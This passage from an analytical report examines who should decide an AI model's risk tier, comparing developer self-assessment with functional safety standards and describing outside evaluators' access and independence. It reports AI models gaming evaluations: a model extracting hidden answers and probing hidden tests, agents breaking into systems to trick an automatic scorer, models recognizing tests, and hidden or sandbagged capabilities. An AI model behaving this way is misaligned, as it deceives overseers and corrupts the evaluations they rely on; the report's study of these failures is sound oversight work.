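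The automated-research threshold has moved most. Anthropic counts it as met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation. The company measures progress in multiples. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, then:

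normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic revised this definition in April and again on 8 July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold isn't met if AI tools speed up research dramatically but something else slows it enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of ever faster improvement.

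METR, a nonprofit evaluator, then reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published nearly four months later, on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

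Anthropic's own assessments followed within a week. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this uncertain. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, it said that the company had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns one model and the second the company's research. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The determination may have appeared in the filing because companies face legal liability for what they leave out of a prospectus.

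It is unclear what the determination triggers. Outside review is compulsory for a report on a model that Anthropic believes has crossed the threshold, but meeting the threshold by expectation does not identify such a model. The METR review shows that Anthropic is willing to arrange outside review before it has to. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether it now has to, since this is a question of interpretation.

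Anthropic also certifies some of the safeguards for this tier. One is internal testing that finds more ways around the model's protections than all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of this goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, built the testing system and judged that it had outperformed the bounty participants.

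### Why developers want to decide

Developers know their models best. Their staff have followed the training, can test versions that don't refuse dangerous requests, and are more likely than outsiders to notice when a low score comes from a badly designed test. This is a strong reason for them to run most of the tests, but a weaker reason to let them judge the results. Boeing's engineers knew MCAS best, and some saw the danger that the company's safety assessment underrated.

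Speed is the second advantage. OpenAI publicly restricted Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion. An assessor under IEC 61508 would first have had to be appointed, draw up a plan and get access to staff, while work on the model continued. A developer should clearly be free to raise a model's tier without waiting for anyone. Speed matters less when the developer decides that a model has not reached a tier, since the main drawback of checking that decision is a later release.

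Confidentiality is the argument that companies make most openly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended heavy redactions in METR's work by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That risk is real, but Anthropic had already shown METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. It has also given six outside researchers the same access as employees, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Confidentiality can therefore justify withholding evidence from the public, but it doesn't require the company to be the only judge of that evidence.

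Assessors are also scarce. Anthropic calls its outside reviews an experiment, because no established organizations or procedures exist for them. It writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 30 November calling for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, with regulators able to block releases. He also announced in the essay that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, although no incident had forced it to.

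The last argument is that companies already err on the side of caution. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical and acted as if it were. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed them. An outside assessor who insisted on proof might have acted later in both cases. But neither company has treated doubt the same way every time. For example, Anthropic was uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2 and kept the lower tier.

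## Why the choice of tier needs its own independent check

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only for certain reports on models past the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic decides whether a model is past it. If the company mistakenly places a model below the threshold, it also removes the requirement for a review that might have caught the mistake. The same problem affects any scheme in which the developer chooses the tier and higher tiers receive more scrutiny.

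The choice of tier needs an independent check even when developers act in good faith, because a badly configured test can place a model too low as easily as a manager with a launch date can. If a developer places a model too high, assessors examine the evidence, and the developer has every reason to point out that it is paying for safeguards it doesn't need. If it places a model too low, no assessors examine the evidence, so underestimates persist over the years while overestimates get corrected. Stricter requirements for high tiers can make this worse, because each one gives developers another reason to find that a model falls below those tiers.

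### How the two standards limit the problem

In both functional safety standards, the result of a classification doesn't determine how independent its reviewers must be. IEC 61508 bases the required independence of those who assess the hazard analysis and the choice of SIL on the harm an accident would cause, while ISO 26262 requires one level of independence for all hazard-analysis reviews, whatever the ASIL. Both also restrict the arguments a company can use to justify a lower grade.

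In IEC's draft, for example, the owner of the pressure tank may leave its ordinary control system, which regulates the outlet valve, outside the safety grades, with no SIL. But the owner then can't claim that the system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and must support the rate they do claim with operating records, a recognized reliability analysis or an industry database. To claim a lower failure rate, the owner has to give the system a SIL and accept the assessment that follows. A low classification therefore limits what the company may assume elsewhere in its calculations.

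For cars, Part 3 of ISO (2018), on hazard analysis, closes a different loophole, in which an analyst lowers a rating by splitting one driving situation into many. Suppose cars spend 20% of their driving time with another vehicle close behind at speed. That is over a tenth, so unintended hard braking gets the top exposure rating and ASIL D. An analyst could split the situation into ten by weather, light and road surface, each covering 2% of driving time. Each would drop one exposure class, and the analysis would show ten hazards at ASIL C instead of one at ASIL D, though the driving hadn't changed. ISO requires analysts to make sure that the level of detail doesn't lower the ASIL in this way, and suggests merging similar situations. It also doesn't let them lower the exposure rating because few cars carry the system, since the rating assumes that every car does.

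An AI developer could do something similar by dividing a cyberattack into twenty narrow scenarios and finding that the model gives only modest help in each.

### Where the comparison with SILs breaks down

Engineers set a SIL or an ASIL from the hazard, before the detailed design exists. A developer has to test a finished model to determine its tier, so an independent check has to involve different work in each case.

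Someone reviewing a hazard analysis can work mostly from documents, such as the plant's records. But a reviewer can't tell from the scores in an AI developer's report what the model would have done if its testers had used better prompts or worked for another week. Checking a tier properly means testing the model, so copying ISO's document review would not be enough. Testing also costs far more than reviewing documents, and it must be repeated for every new model.

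Analysts can guess too high or too low about how often a valve sticks, but errors in capability testing mostly make a model look weaker than it is, because a test can fail to draw out an ability. There are exceptions, such as a model that saw the answers during training. An underestimate can put the model in a tier that requires no independent check. The result also arrives after the company has paid for the training and wants to recover the cost.

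Functional safety also deals with hazards that are discovered late, but they are the exception there, whereas late discovery is the normal case with frontier models. IEC's draft requires a new hazard analysis if later decisions change the basis of the earlier one. In its example, analysts have considered only that a safety valve could fail open or fail closed. When engineers examine the detailed design of the control system, they discover that the valve can also oscillate, which creates another way for an accident to happen.

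On balance these differences make an independent check of the tier more expensive than its counterpart in engineering, and also more necessary.

### One model, three estimates

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much judgment goes into a measurement. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

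Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

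| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

Changing only the scoring rule made the highest estimate at least 24 times the lowest. On the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer points out. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating attempts was not a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran up to more than five working years. If a tier had started at 40 hours, the scoring rule would have determined whether Sol reached it. METR considered none of the three numbers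 a robust measurement.

It also isn't obvious which rule is right. For a tier about automated research, counting cheating as failure makes sense, because a researcher who steals the answer hasn't done the research. For a cybersecurity tier, breaking into the test environment is itself some evidence of the ability in question. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a similar case from March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a web-research test called BrowseComp. The paper observes that the reasoning ability the test was meant to measure also let the model get around it.

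After its own measurement failed, METR still judged that Sol fell below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment was probably sound, but relying partly on the developer's evidence made METR less likely to catch an error in that evidence.

Anthropic's automated-research threshold raises the same difficulty. One way to meet it is for AI progress to reach twice its earlier speed. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR, working inside the company from August to October 2026, estimated about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, explains that METR's number was higher because it included models that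 Anthropic had not yet released. An outsider with only the public figure would have placed the company below the threshold, while one with the internal data would have placed it roughly at the threshold.

METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the improvement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold had already been crossed.

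The choice of tasks matters as much as the scoring. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new measurements included much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On tasks that a computer can mark, progress stayed on its exponential trend. A developer deciding whether its model can automate research could defend a higher or a lower tier depending on which group of tasks it weighted more heavily.

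### Abilities that tests miss

Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, more attempts and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities, made without describing the elicitation used, is only a claim about one testing configuration. It cites the evaluator Apollo Research, which found that models often fail when asked once without tools but succeed with better support.

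Researchers can measure this gap by hiding an ability on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reviews such experiments. In some, researchers trained a model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often worked. In a 2025 experiment, prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning recovered it in one model, whose developers had suppressed it by a different method. A tester who relied on prompts would have judged that model harmless at coding. These cases are artificial, and abilities that a model never learned to hide may be easier to find, but the experiments show that a low score after a lot of prompting doesn't prove low ability.

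Some developers say they match their elicitation effort to that of a likely attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that promises to extrapolate elicitation resources to those available to the relevant threat actors. The review scored that promise 75% and called for specifics, such as how much computing power the developer would spend on fine-tuning. Without such a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer tried hard enough.

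A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which came from tests. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest scored highest.

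Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *SayDo* (2026) put language models in control of simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. But the two groups of episodes may differ in other ways, and *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the right answer, then went ahead anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether its behavior matches what its developer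 intends, because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

Most of this research is about whether a model behaves well, but a tier depends on what the model can do, so the worry is sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks for long-term goals. Weak elicitation therefore probably causes more tiers to be set too low today than sandbagging does. That could change if models keep getting better at recognizing tests, and the tests would give little warning.

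### What a second assessor adds

A calculation shows how much it matters when an outside assessor is called in. Suppose the developer and the assessor each have a 0.3 probability of missing that a model belongs in a high tier. These probabilities are illustrative and don't come from any study.

If the developer calls the outsider only after reporting the high tier itself, the miss rate stays at 0.30 however accurate the outsider is, because the outsider never sees the 30 models in 100 that the developer missed. If the developer may also drop to the lower tier whenever the outsider disagrees, and their errors are unrelated, the outsider will wrongly clear 21 of the 70 models that the developer caught, and the miss rate will rise to 0.51.

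If the outsider always tests the model and either party's finding is enough to assign the high tier, a model slips through only when both miss it. Write *m* for each one's miss rate and *ρ* for the correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always miss the same models:

probability that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

*m*² is the chance that two unrelated assessors both miss. The second term, the covariance, is the extra chance of a joint miss that comes from shared errors. With *m* = 0.3, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*.

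| Arrangement | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Outsider called only after the developer reports the high tier | 0.30 |
| Outsider always called, *ρ* = 0 | 0.09 |
| Outsider always called, *ρ* = 0.5 | 0.195 |
| Outsider always called, *ρ* = 1 | 0.30 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the outsider would catch 70% of all high-tier models, but only 35% of those the developer has missed. The second check is still worth having because it cuts the miss rate by about a third, but it also increases false alarms. If each assessor wrongly reports the high tier for 10% of lower-tier models, at least one of them will do so for 14.5% at the same correlation.

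The correlation rises when both assessors use the same tests. If a test set has no task that brings out a certain skill, both get the same reassuring score. Prompts can cause the same problem. Li and colleagues found that prompts chosen because they worked well on one model performed near chance on others, and that nobody could tell in advance which models a fixed set would work badly on. They were studying test recognition, but the same problem probably affects tests of dangerous abilities, so two assessors who share a standard set of prompts could both underrate the same model. Shared evidence also raises the correlation, as when METR used OpenAI's benchmark scores for Sol, and so does shared training, as the students' programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment suggested.

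When an outsider repeats the developer's own test and gets a different score, somebody has made a mistake or misreported. Back-checks in Gujarat exposed the auditors this way. But repeating a test can't reveal an ability that the test doesn't measure. An outsider therefore needs to repeat some of the developer's tests and also run some that the developer hasn't seen. The unseen tests require enough access to fine-tune the model.

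Outside evaluators also miss more when they are rushed. NPR reports that the nonprofit SecureBio had four business days to test Astra's biological abilities before its release. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. If the outsider's miss rate is 0.6 while the developer's stays at 0.3, the probability that both miss is 0.18 even if their errors are unrelated, twice the figure in the table.

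### When caution is an answer

The best reply to this argument is that developers can treat a model as belonging to the higher tier when in doubt, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The model then gets the extra scrutiny before anyone has confirmed that it belongs there.

Car engineers use the same principle. When a rating is hard to make, ISO advises analysts to choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt. The advice appears in a note, which makes it guidance and not a requirement. The independent review still follows, so the project's own analysts are not the only people who judge whether there is doubt.

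How much caution helps depends on the kind of mistake the developer makes. Suppose, again for illustration, that out of 100 high-tier models a developer recognizes 70, is unsure about 20 and confidently places 10 too low. Classifying every doubtful case upwards leaves 10 misses, about half as many as an outsider with a correlation of 0.5 would leave, so caution is the better and cheaper remedy. If instead 10 cases are doubtful and 20 are confident mistakes, caution leaves 20 misses and does no better than the outsider.

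Weak elicitation tends to produce errors that raise no doubt. Sol's cheating was easy to see, so METR had a reason to doubt the result. A model that fails a badly prompted test gets a low score, which gives evaluators no reason to test again. Being cautious when in doubt also requires a rule for what counts as doubt. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 despite its doubts. That may have been right, but a developer that decides case by case how much doubt justifies a higher tier is still choosing the tier alone.

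So caution answers the argument if the rule is binding, doubt is defined in advance, and confident mistakes are rare. The first two conditions depend on how the rule is written. Checking the third requires testing models that the developer is sure belong in a lower tier. METR tested Sol in this way and agreed with OpenAI about the self-improvement tier. But OpenAI chose to provide the model, and a developer can decline to provide the next one.

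## What outside evaluators of frontier models can see, publish and refuse

METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI let it, and other outside evaluators also depend on the developer's consent. Under IEC 61508, assessors have full access and give a verdict at the end. Evaluators of frontier models have to negotiate with the company they evaluate over what they may see and publish, and none of them can stop a release.

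Strictly speaking, the IEC assessor can't stop a deployment either, because the owner decides after the verdict. But that verdict has to cover the whole system. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. An evaluator working on those terms starts from the company's claims and may never examine what the company left out.

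### Who the evaluators are

METR, a nonprofit, began inside the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in 2023. The center could not test the final version or fine-tune the model itself, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a statement that it would need to do both to judge the model's dangerous abilities reliably. METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, for which the companies provided computing credits.

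Several other nonprofits have narrower specialties. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and Transluce examines model behavior and investigates incidents. Redwood Research works on loss of control, and SecureBio works on biology. Commercial firms have joined them, including Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, and Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models.

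The British and American governments also have testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, has published tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. Both are publicly funded, so a developer that dislikes a finding can't cut off their income. Readers can also compare the British institute's results with the developer's own system card. But neither body is a licensing authority, and both still depend on the developer for access to a model before its release.

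### Days before a release

Evaluators who test a model before launch usually have little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and reduced the scope of its assessment.

As written, Clause 8 of IEC's draft prevents this, because the assessors have to approve the plan. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall under AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators describe their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Disclosure lets readers know to trust the result less, but it doesn't replace the missing tests.

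An evaluator can also refuse the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate their terms. If SecureBio had refused, Astra would probably have launched on the same date, without one of its few outside checks. Under IEC 61508, by contrast, a project can't claim to conform to the standard without an assessor, so a company whose assessor walks away has to find another before it can make that claim.

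### Six days at OpenAI

The same questions arise when an accident is investigated, but there is no launch date. In late July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least to review them.

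OpenAI then gave access to two people from METR and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the raw written reasoning that outsiders rarely see, and arranged conversations with its staff. Neither METR nor Redwood took payment.

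The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that the agents had most often broken in to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it. The Decoder had summarized OpenAI's July disclosure as saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Some agents did want solutions to particular tasks, but locking away the answers would have removed only part of the incentive.

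The agreement confined the investigators to what the agents did, why they did it and how they worked together. Greenblatt (2026), who summarized the work under the same title, lists what it excluded:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good

Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. OpenAI has since said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task.

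Greenblatt thanked OpenAI for the transcripts and called the arrangement an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. Both have a point, because nobody outside OpenAI would otherwise have read those transcripts, but an IEC assessor's main question is whether the protections were adequate, and the agreement excluded that question.

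### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic had nearly the opposite limits. Over about 11 weeks, METR read the private version of the August Risk Report and internal research data, and could see how staff rated their own productivity. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

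The restrictions on METR's assessment came at publication. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say when a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is an improvement on its review of Anthropic's February report, which also relied heavily on non-public evidence. That review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

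The access showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true value could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

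The public sentence was therefore literally consistent with the estimate. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, so readers needed to know that the company thought it might already have reached that threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Only someone with both documents could have noticed the understatement, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators read the internal version of every risk report.

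The redactions also make METR's work hard to check. Its own team disagreed about some of the estimates, and an outside statistician can't settle this without the data. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions and accepted this drawback. He also wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". That seems fair for the conclusions, but McCandlish is one of the two people who decide which tier Anthropic's models have reached, and he was defending limits on what the public could learn about such a decision.

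### Employee-like access

On 12 September, while METR was working, Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with what he called "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which mentions outside evaluators.

The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The details behind a model's progress can be both valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging the risk. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

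Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content.

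Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators and is still developing the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The levels reflect how much Anthropic trusts an evaluator with, not how dangerous the model is, so a model near the higher weapons threshold could still get a reviewer who needs permission to publish.

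A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a test of the monitors. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that OpenAI linked the program to its White House commitments.

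Transluce's access terms are the most fully documented. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have access for six weeks from early December to a handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and the safety case documents. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers.

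Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. OpenAI's worst incidents this year involved internal models, so the public report may omit the most relevant evidence. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, which is more than IEC's clause 8 provides.

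The following table compares the main engagements on time, access and publication.

| Evaluator and developer | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Three people, six days in total | About 1,300 transcripts from the incident, some staff | Own report, on the agreed scope only |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 11 weeks | Internal research data, private Risk Report, interviews | Conclusions, with most of the key evidence redacted |
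| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Roughly that of internal risk teams | No approval needed, narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and documents | Own report, on released models only |

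Six people working for four months is a lot by the standards of functional safety, where Lundteigen counts an assessment in days. But a frontier model is much harder to understand than a shutdown valve, and most of these teams are still allowed to examine only what the developer has agreed to. METR's embedded team comes closest to IEC's requirement of full access. Its access excluded the architecture, though, which may matter because a model's design partly determines whether its reasoning appears as text that a monitor can read.

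None of the five engagements ends in the kind of verdict an IEC assessor gives, either. Apollo, for example, will test four claims, including one that training didn't encourage models to subvert their safeguards. It can reject a claim publicly, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits as essential. But OpenAI hasn't agreed to delay anything if Apollo rejects a claim.

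Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but argued that the program fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She noted that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

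### Three dismissals

Anyone who assesses a company from inside depends on employees who are willing to talk. At Boeing, the representatives who worried about MCAS kept their concerns within the company, and the FAA never heard them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the end of September raised the question of what its staff can safely tell an evaluator.

The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. Associated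 Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three said in an open letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI gives a different reason. In AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. OpenAI's research leaders responded to their letter on 9 October with a note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces. They wrote that the breach went beyond what the letter described, that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI forgives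 mistakes made in good faith. They didn't say what the further breach was.

Outsiders can't determine which account is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it had told the three researchers about the additional breach. He also notes that most commentators outside the company sided with the researchers, but their sympathy isn't evidence about what happened. A company has to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, and evaluators would get less access if it couldn't.

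Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his characterization, but the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Six weeks later, OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo under which the assessors may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

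A list of approved contacts lets employees know which conversations are safe. But it doesn't help anyone who was overlooked when the list was drawn up, and that person may be the one who knows about a problem. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps keep rumors out of Apollo's reports, and Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a point. But an employee with a safety complaint would have to expect the company to hear of it. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress barred supervisors from interfering with the work that manufacturers' employees did for the FAA. OpenAI's employees have only the company's assurance that it doesn't dismiss people for raising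 concerns.

### Money and closeness

Outside evaluators are tiny beside the companies they assess. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than five times the $13.6 million it received in contributions in all of 2024. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. The six people embedded at Anthropic are therefore at least 12% of METR's staff, and METR has also promised OpenAI two assessments.

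Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced $40 million in new funding. Such companies can expand faster than charities, but they need customers, and model developers are an obvious source.

Most of the nonprofits avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees. METR is funded by donations, and Transluce will take no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Refusing fees doesn't make them fully independent. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that receiving free computing and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies, and METR shares a research center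 with some of the companies' employees.

Ties between evaluators and developers arise from expertise, though a larger field might loosen them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who previously worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need people with real expertise, whose careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which deal better with people moving between the two sides than with friendships.

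Embedding evaluators in a company probably improves their evidence but further weakens their independence. After months in the same building, an evaluator understands the company better but may start to see problems as its staff do. The evaluator also has more to lose by publishing something unwelcome, since the developer can decline to renew the arrangement. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the issue goes beyond payment and asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavorable report. The auditors in Gujarat faced the same risk of losing business until someone other than the plant chose and paid them.

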